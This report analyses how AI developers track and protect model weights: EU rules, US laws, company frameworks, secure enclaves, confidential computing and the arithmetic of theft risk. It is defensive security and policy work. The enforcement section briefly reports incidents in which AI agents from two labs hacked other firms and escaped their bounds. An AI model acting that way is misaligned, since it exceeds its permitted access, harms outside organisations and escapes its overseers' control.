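Companies can choose whether to sign the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 28 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the registry. Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot aren't on the list. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the AI Act if it offers its models in the EU, but it has to show that it complies in another way.

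### Microsoft's objection

While the experts were still writing the Code, some companies complained that it was too detailed. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a two-page lobbying paper, objects to "overly prescriptive expectations" about security, including how developers would have to protect stored weights. It calls for measures that depend on the risk and specify the result, and recommends referring to existing technical standards for the details.

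The paper doesn't name its author, but the German parliament's lobbying register lists it among the documents that Microsoft's German subsidiary sent to the economics ministry on 10 February 2025 (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2024).

Microsoft had a reasonable point, because security methods change quickly and a company following a fixed list could waste effort on a worthless early checkpoint while neglecting something more important. A registry could also become paperwork that staff complete once and never check against the logs.

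The final text of the Code addresses much of this by letting signatories replace any listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective. They must justify the replacement in the model report they send to the AI Office. A company could therefore do without a conventional registry, but it would still need "accountability" for every stored copy, which seems hard to achieve without some record of where the copies are.

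The standards that Microsoft recommended also weaken the objection as it applies to the registry. One of them, NIST's SP 800-53, is a catalogue of security controls for US government systems. Under its "information location" control, an organisation documents which parts of its systems store particular information. A weight registry applies the same idea to model weights.

Microsoft seems to have become less concerned about this point. Its April 2025 comments, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, still criticise the draft as inflexible but don't repeat the complaint about stored weights. Microsoft later signed the Code. It may still have disliked the registry but had more pressing objections.

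### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these parts of the AI Act on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The fines are for breaking the Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity but doesn't mention a registry, so a signatory without one would not be fined automatically. But it would find it harder to show that its security was adequate, and the Commission can ask for documents.

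The first enforcement test of the EU's AI Act concerns the behaviour of AI agents, not how developers track copies of weights. In October 2026, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on the Commission's response to incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had hacked other firms. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies as of 6 December and that formal investigations could begin that month.

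An investigation into how agents escaped could lead officials to ask which systems the agents could reach and whether any of those systems stored weights. But there is no public sign so far that the Commission has asked either company for its registry.

### American laws, company policies and a withdrawn export rule

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers. The law doesn't specify which protections to use, but a company that fails to follow its own framework faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company's framework said it kept a complete registry of its copies, the company would have to keep one.

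SB 53 also requires developers to report serious incidents to the state. Weight theft counts as one only if it results in death or injury, so a developer wouldn't have to report a theft under that heading if no one was killed or injured.

New York's RAISE Act takes much the same approach as California's law, after amendments that brought it closer. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027.

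The leading developers' own frameworks focus on how well the weights are protected. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends one of RAND's security levels for each dangerous capability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has defined its security standards by the attackers they should stop, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes types of control, such as restricted access and monitoring. In the versions published in 2025, none of the three companies promised to limit or disclose the number of copies. All three signed the EU's Code, and so agreed to track their copies more closely than these frameworks required.

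In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries. It covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and made exceptions for companies based in the US and certain allied countries. A developer would have had to know which country each copy was going to and who would receive it, but not how many copies it had. The department announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it.

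| Measure | Count of copies? | Locations? | Protection? | Description? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | No | Yes, for stored weights | Yes, with alternatives allowed | Yes, to the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Only what the company promises | Yes, published |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | Similar to California | Yes, published |
| Google DeepMind's framework | No | No | Yes, by RAND level | Yes, published |
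| Anthropic's framework | No | No | Yes, by type of attacker | Yes, published |
| OpenAI's framework | No | No | Yes, by type of control | Yes, published |
| US export rule (withdrawn) | No | Destination country | Mainly through licences | No |

No frontier developer appears to have published a count of the copies of any model whose weights it keeps secret. A company may fear that the number would help attackers, though a total would be of little use to them without locations. A count that included serving units would also be out of date within hours. A developer could more usefully publish the number of custodians and security domains that hold its stored copies, since these numbers change slowly and matter more to the risk of theft. With a working registry, it could produce both figures in minutes.

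## How far can the number of copies be reduced, and how much does that lower the risk?

A developer with a working registry can see which copies it could do without. The number of copies in accelerator memory depends mostly on demand, because each serving unit can answer only so many requests. The developer has more choice over how many places hold the weights, and most proposals for cutting copies would reduce that number. Other proposals would leave many copies in place and are intended to make each one useless to a thief.

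### A few central locations

The mildest proposal is RAND's SL3 rule, under which a developer gathers its weights in a small number of centrally managed locations. The developer could presumably still run thousands of serving units there, and would mainly have to give up stray copies, such as those on researchers' servers and old test machines. RAND also assumes that frontier models must be online at all times, which limits how far a company can isolate them and still sell access.

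Keeping the weights at fewer sites slows a single answer only slightly. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a user 10,000 km from the nearest site waits about an extra tenth of a second for the round trip. Someone reading a chat answer would hardly notice, but an AI agent that calls the model 1,000 times in a row would take about 100 seconds longer.

To survive the loss of any one of *n* equal sites, a service needs *n* ÷ (*n* − 1) times the usual capacity. The table applies this to a service that would otherwise need 120 serving units.

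| Sites | Units at each site | Total copies in memory |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24 | 144 |
| 3 | 60 | 180 |
| 2 | 120 | 240 |

Going from six sites to two therefore adds 96 copies. With a single site, spare units don't help if the whole building loses power.

### Weight enclaves

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues goes much further. Each weight enclave, the protected area for systems that need direct access to the weights, must fit inside one physical facility. A developer may have several enclaves in different places but may not link them directly over a network. The enclaves are part of a larger company network with no internet connection. Answers and other small outputs can leave an enclave for the rest of that network, but hardware limits the rate. Anything too large for the limit must be moved on encrypted drives.

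The limit works because a model is much larger than its answers. The draft leaves the exact rate open, but one megabit per second, for example, would allow 31,250 tokens per second at 32 bits (about four characters of text) per token. At that rate, a thief who had defeated every other control and could use the whole connection would need 185 days to send out a two-terabyte model, or 46 days for the half-terabyte compressed version.

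A limit of one megabit per second might be enough for a company's own researchers, and the draft suggests saving bandwidth by removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. That limit would be far too low for serving the public. Even in the low case, the hypothetical service with a billion users generates 23.1 million tokens per second at its peak, which takes about 740 megabits per second. At that rate, a two-terabyte model could be copied out in six hours. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a developer needs other controls if the outputs aren't much smaller than the model.

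Enclaves aren't expected to serve the public. Their main intended use is by a company close to automating AI research, which would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. A company that wanted to do both would have to sell access to a less capable model or keep another, less protected copy outside the SL5 network.

Training across several sites is the biggest unsolved problem. Encrypted drives can move a lot of data (a 14 TB checkpoint delivered in a day averages 1.3 gigabits per second), but the receiving site has to wait a day for it. Cursor, by comparison, sent new weights to its generating clusters after every training step. According to the draft, training across distant sites may be infeasible under this rule. The draft's only suggestion, labelled speculative, is reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange gradients once a day by drive.

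The rule could change if long-distance links turn out to be safe enough. Thiergart and colleagues ask for evidence on whether several encryption devices in a row could protect such a link from the most capable states. They also leave open how to keep the network running when one of these devices fails and cuts the connection. It is also uncertain whether accelerators with the necessary security features will be available in time for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, as the group behind the draft wants.

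### Data centres that only run finished models

RAND's secure inference data centres, proposed in August 2026, avoid the training problem because they hold only trained models. The design divides a facility into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. An intruder who controls the line that brings questions in can't use it to take weights out. For the most sensitive components, RAND wants formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a component follows its specification.

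RAND says operators could build such centres today with proven technology. But limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Because the serving software is hard to change, operators also miss improvements like the vLLM updates that let each chip do about 50% more work.

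*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes even stricter choices for a data centre that has to withstand attack by a state. The data centre has no networking, runs fixed software and keeps very few people on site. It is available only intermittently and its users have to tolerate delays, so it would suit a laboratory with a long list of calculations better than a chat service. Emergency responders could hardly rely on it, so RAND's August design may balance security and availability differently. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside", but their evidence is a short set of slides about a design exercise, without measurements.

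### Confinement that other countries can check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which Thiergart co-wrote, also gives a medium feasibility rating to confining a model's weights to a few data centres that inspectors can monitor, and estimates that this would take one to five years.

Under a treaty, the security would have to work against the people who run the site, because the party likely to cheat is the government or developer that hosts the data centre and employs the guards. The report therefore calls for countries to collaborate on security, and says they would probably have to monitor it continuously.

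A developer under such a treaty couldn't put a copy on a customer's premises unless inspectors could go there. The report recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military installations, because inspections nearby might expose other secrets. The copy of o3 on Los Alamos's classified network would be very hard to include in inspections.

The report also considers ways to let the weights spread more widely while still knowing where the model runs:

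- A developer could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them, but those chips may not be secure enough.
- It could keep a small part of the model, such as one layer, in a monitored data centre that every other machine has to call. The report calls this speculative, partly because nobody outside must be able to reproduce the missing part. It could also be slow. If each token needed its own round trip of a tenth of a second, a user would get at most ten tokens per second.
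- Governments could restrict nearly all the world's AI chips to approved models. The report estimates two to six years for this, and doubts that it would work for a model small enough to run on consumer hardware.

The next table compares the drawbacks of the four proposals for keeping weights in fewer locations. Some entries come from the proposals, and others follow from their designs.

| Proposal | Speed of answers | Resilience | Training across sites | Sales |
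|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's SL3 rule | Slightly slower for distant users | Needs more spare units | Possible between approved sites | Harder to offer copies on customers' premises |
| Weight enclaves | Limited by the cap on output | Enclaves can't quickly send each other weights | By drive, if at all | No public service from inside |
| Secure inference data centres | Possible delays | Intermittent in Comer and Young's version | Not intended | Mainly government and emergency users |
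| Confinement under a treaty | Slower for distant users | Few other sites to fall back on | Only between monitored sites | Only from monitored sites |

### From an encrypted file to a running model

Confidential computing allows copies in many places but lets only approved software read them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design built around an enclave. Here the word means a protected area inside a computer, as in OpenMined's tests, and not a secure building. The process works like this:

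1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key. It then encrypts the data key with a second key, which stays inside a key service.
2. The developer puts the encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage, along with the encrypted data key.
3. A server starts a program called a loader inside an enclave. The hardware measures the loader by calculating hashes of its code.
4. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the measurements and the public key.
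5. The enclave sends the attestation and the encrypted data key to the key service.
6. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with those of the approved loader. If they match, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
7. The enclave uses its private key to recover the data key, decrypts the weights and loads them into the accelerators.

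Someone who steals the files from cloud storage can't read them. Someone who intercepts the reply in step 6 can't read them either, because the private key never leaves the enclave. The developer can use the same approved loader for many models because it contains no secrets of its own.

An attacker's best target may then be the key service. The cloud company's own key service is the easiest to use, but an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account could change the service's rules and request the key. The developer can avoid this by running a key service on its own machine, but must then build it securely and connect it to the servers over an outside network.

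A third option is to run the key service inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 as effectively including this. This option is harder to build, partly because some enclaves have no permanent storage, so a key held in memory is lost when the enclave stops.

For especially dangerous models, the developer can disconnect the key service except when a server needs to load the weights. A serving unit that runs for weeks needs the key only at the start. But if the unit fails at night, its replacement may have to wait until someone reconnects the service.

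The loader needs just as much care, because it handles the decrypted weights. The developer and the cloud company should both be able to read its source code and check that the finished program matches that code. If an intruder alters the program before the developer approves its measurements, the key service will release the key to the altered version.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic cover only the machines that answer requests. They warn that an insecure backup can defeat the protection on those machines, and that unencrypted weights usually already exist on the systems that trained the model. A developer could destroy those unencrypted copies once the encrypted version is ready, but if it still wanted to study or fine-tune the model, it would have to move that work into enclaves too.

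### What confidential computing costs and leaves open

Jain and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which confidential computing made answers about 10–20% slower. OpenMined's researchers report a computing overhead of under 5% for their evaluation enclaves, so the overhead seems to vary with the system and the task. If confidential computing also reduced the number of requests a service could handle per second by 10–20%, a fleet of 100 serving units would need 11 to 25 more to keep up, which would increase the number of copies.

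Confidential computing doesn't yet cover every chip that developers use. elsiejang1 reports that Google's TPUs, which Anthropic uses along with other chips, don't support it. According to Jain and colleagues, Nvidia's version can protect at most 72 GPUs together, in a single Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. In early 2025, each unit that DeepSeek used to generate output had 144 chips. A unit that large would need separate encryption for traffic between racks, and one unprotected machine would break the protection for the whole unit.

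Thiergart and colleagues list further gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on a protected area in the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code, while the draft standard calls for accelerators that do both themselves. Current chips also can't prevent an attacker from combining approved operations in a way that leaks data. Manufacturers need years to add security features, so a developer has to request them long before it needs them.

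The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing as the field's fourth most important priority. According to the agenda, a substantial gap remains between demonstrations and production systems, and there is no common standard for attestation across different chips. The agenda's support for confidential computing isn't fully independent of RAND's or of the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, because Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav worked on both the agenda and RAND's 2024 study, and Lahav co-founded Pattern Labs, now called Irregular.

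### Weights that a customer can run but not read

With attested key release, a developer could also put copies on a customer's premises without trusting the customer's administrators. NVIDIA has published a reference architecture for this, in which the developer controls the weights and the customer controls the data. This is a hardware vendor's design, so it doesn't show how well the arrangement would resist a determined customer.

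In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released a standard for the same purpose called the Weight Custody Manifest (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The developer signs a list of conditions that a machine has to meet. The machine asks a key broker for a single-use challenge, a value that stops anyone from reusing an old attestation. The machine's attestation has to include that challenge, a measurement of the running software and a key for receiving the reply. The broker checks the signatures and whether the certificates have been revoked, and sends the decryption key only if everything matches.

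The developer can withdraw access if the conditions change. That should stop a machine from getting the key again, but the developer can't be sure of removing weights the machine has already decrypted.

OPAQUE says it completed this exchange on an Nvidia H100 accelerator and on separate AMD and Intel servers at Microsoft and Google. Two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files, which helps outsiders check that the program matches its source code.

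The public tests show much less, because they use artificial attestations and skip the cryptographic check of the accelerator. All 91 pass, which confirms that the code follows the standard's rules, for instance by refusing the key when something doesn't match. A developer would still have to test the machines it plans to use. Going by Pogorelec's description, neither set of results covers a frontier model spread across dozens of accelerators.

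### Hardware built to hold weights

*AI Security Priorities* also proposes a secure weight module, a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the computation with them. It would have no operating system and would accept only a few kinds of request. The weights would go into a section of memory that the device writes once. Fixed connections would let the processor use the weights but not send them out. A separate circuit would check for invalid operations.

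A device this simple would give attackers fewer ways in than a general-purpose server, and engineers might be able to prove that its main protections work. The agenda sets a target of less than 10% performance loss. According to the agenda, the accelerator's restricted design would probably reduce speed more than the security checks would. It cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop tamper resistance against a leading state, and describes the complete module as likely several years away.

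Even a perfect module wouldn't prevent distillation. The agenda suggests returning less information with each answer, adding a little noise and watching for suspicious patterns of questions, but it describes the problem as unsolved. The module is also difficult to maintain, because updating its internal software can change its attestation, and every key service then has to recognise the new version.

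### Scrambled memory

CloakLM, Jain and colleagues' software, works on existing accelerators. It shuffles the order in which a server loads the model's layers, and it scatters their contents across the accelerator's memory. The serving program keeps a map, so it can use the weights normally. Someone who obtains the raw memory contents without the map gets fragments in an unknown order. CloakLM also fills idle capacity on the link between processor and accelerator with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone trying to copy data over it.

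The overhead was small once the model was running:

| When | Measured overhead |
|---|---|
| Processing a prompt or generating a token | None measurable |
| Loading the model | About 1.1 seconds per gigabyte |
| Shuffling the memory | About 1.5 seconds per accelerator |

At the measured loading rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 18 minutes longer to start, though loading several accelerators in parallel could shorten this. An operator with slower-starting units may want to keep more spares running. Repeating the shuffle protects better against someone who watches for a long time, but doing it too often slows the service. Performance stayed stable with one shuffle every 1,500 steps.

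In one test, the researchers rebuilt up to 11 GB of an unprotected model from a copy of the memory in about eight hours. When CloakLM protected the model, they couldn't rebuild even 64 MB in that time. They tested a second attack only in a hardware simulation, on a small program that sorts inputs into two categories. The stolen program's accuracy fell from about 90% to about 50%, no better than guessing.

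The tests used models of up to 30 billion parameters and accelerators less powerful than those that run frontier models. The paper aims to make theft harder but doesn't guarantee secrecy. It assumes that the attacker hasn't taken over the server that holds the map, and it acknowledges that attackers may adapt.

### The limit set by physical attacks

A chip has to work with readable weights, so someone with physical access and enough skill may be able to get around its protections. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the makers of commercial confidential computing products exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. Today's products therefore can't be assumed to provide the protection against physical attacks that RAND's SL4 and SL5 benchmarks require.

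A physical attack on one chip could put copies elsewhere at risk. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature doesn't show whether an attacker has already extracted the signing key from the hardware. With that key, the attacker could pose as an approved machine and request the data key. A developer can limit the damage by approving individual chips instead of every chip of a given type, and by encrypting each site's copy with a different data key.

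Confidential computing therefore protects best against remote intruders and ordinary administrators, and less well against a custodian that owns the building and can study the machines for months. For the most valuable models, the developer still has to care how many buildings hold the weights and who guards them.

### Do fewer copies mean less risk?

Keeping fewer copies lowers the risk, but how much depends on whether one break-in exposes one copy or many. The percentages in the rest of this section are illustrative, because nobody has published measured rates.

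Suppose each copy has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others. With *n* copies, the chance that at least one is stolen is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Copies | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

By this calculation, a developer with 54,320 copies, as in the high case for a billion users, would be almost certain to have its weights stolen within a year. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public theft as of December 2025. Some thefts may have gone unnoticed, and developers may have had far fewer copies, but the assumption of independence is also wrong, because most replicas share a security domain with many others. If all 1,000 copies were in one domain and were always compromised together, the risk would be 0.1%, the chance of a single break-in, rather than 63%.

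Counting domains makes more sense than counting copies. Five independent domains, each with a 0.5% yearly risk, have a total yearly risk of 1 − 0.995⁵ = 2.5%. If the developer adds a partner with a 2% risk, the total rises to 1 − (0.995⁵ × 0.98) = 4.4%, even if the partner has only one copy. The next table starts from those six domains and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Yearly risk afterwards |
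|---|---|
| None | 4.4% |
| Remove 90% of the replicas in every domain, if they fall together | 4.4% |
| Remove one of the 0.5% domains | 3.9% |
| Halve the partner's risk, to 1% | 3.5% |
| Halve the risk in all five other domains | 3.2% |
| Bring the partner's risk down to 0.5% | 3.0% |
| Remove the partner | 2.5% |

When the risks are this small, the total risk is close to their sum. Removing a domain therefore lowers the total by roughly that domain's own risk, and the partner contributes as much as four of the others. elsiejang1 writes that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre they run in. They are less secure than that, because the other five domains add more than two percentage points to the partner's 2%.

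Of the options in the table, removing the partner lowers the total risk most, but the developer may lose customers who need that partner's service. If the developer moves the work to one of its own domains instead, the extra staff and machines could make that domain less secure. If that domain's risk rises from 0.5% to 1%, the total is 3.0%, the same as if the developer had kept the partner and raised its security to the standard of the rest. Improving the partner's security is the better choice when the partner brings in a lot of business and the improvement is affordable. Removing the partner is more dependable if it won't allow inspections or can't meet the standard.

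The six domains may not be independent either. If they use the same serving software, one flaw in it could let an attacker into all of them. Without assuming independence, the chance that at least one is breached can be anywhere from 2%, the largest single risk, to 4.5%, the sum of all six. As more of the risk comes from a shared flaw, removing any one domain helps the developer less and fixing the flaw helps more.

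### When replicas do matter

Each replica inside a domain adds its own risk if a thief can take it without breaking into the whole domain. For example, a failed drive might leave the building with a full set of weight files on it. Suppose a domain has a 0.5% shared risk, and each copy adds an independent risk of one in a million.

| Copies in the domain | Yearly risk | After halving the copies | After halving the shared risk |
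|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.60% | 0.55% | 0.35% |
| 10,000 | 1.49% | 1.00% | 1.24% |

At about 5,000 copies, the copies' separate risks add up to the shared risk, so removing copies and improving the domain's security are equally effective. With 1,000 copies, the developer gains more by improving security, and with 10,000 it gains more by removing copies. When removing copies, the developer should start with the disk caches, because a full set of files on one drive is easier to carry away than a copy spread over the memory of 64 chips.

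The risk also depends on how long each copy exists. If an outside tester's systems have a 2% yearly risk, spread evenly over the year, a copy that stays there for three weeks adds about 0.12%. If nobody deletes it, it adds the full 2% every year. Deleting a copy promptly therefore gives most of the benefit of never making it, provided that nobody kept a backup.

### When concentration makes things worse

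A thief needs only one complete copy, so spreading copies of the same model over more domains doesn't make its theft any less damaging. Moving the copies from five domains into one should reduce the risk, unless that domain becomes about five times as likely to be breached as each of the five was. That could happen if attackers put much more effort into breaching it or if too many people need access to it.

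Keeping different models in one domain lowers the average number stolen only if it lets the developer protect them better. Suppose a developer has five different models, each in its own domain with a 0.5% annual risk of theft. It has about a 2.5% chance of losing at least one in a year, but almost no chance of losing all five. If it puts them all in one domain with the same 0.5% risk, a theft is less likely, but a single break-in can expose all five. The average number of models lost per year is the same in both cases. Even if one domain can be protected better, the developer may still prefer to keep its most dangerous model apart.

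For outages, extra sites help. Suppose a site is out of service 1% of the time and has a 0.5% yearly risk of theft. A second site, independent of the first and able to carry the full load, changes both figures:

| Sites | Time with no service per year | Yearly risk of theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 hours | 0.5% |
| 2 | 53 minutes | 1.0% |

A company with a billion users would probably accept the extra half percentage point of risk, while a research group that can wait a few days might not. The group still needs protection against losing the weights altogether, for instance in a fire. An encrypted backup adds little risk if the key is kept in a different domain. If a thief has a 2% chance of getting the backup in a year and an independent 0.5% chance of getting the key, the chance of getting both is 0.01%.
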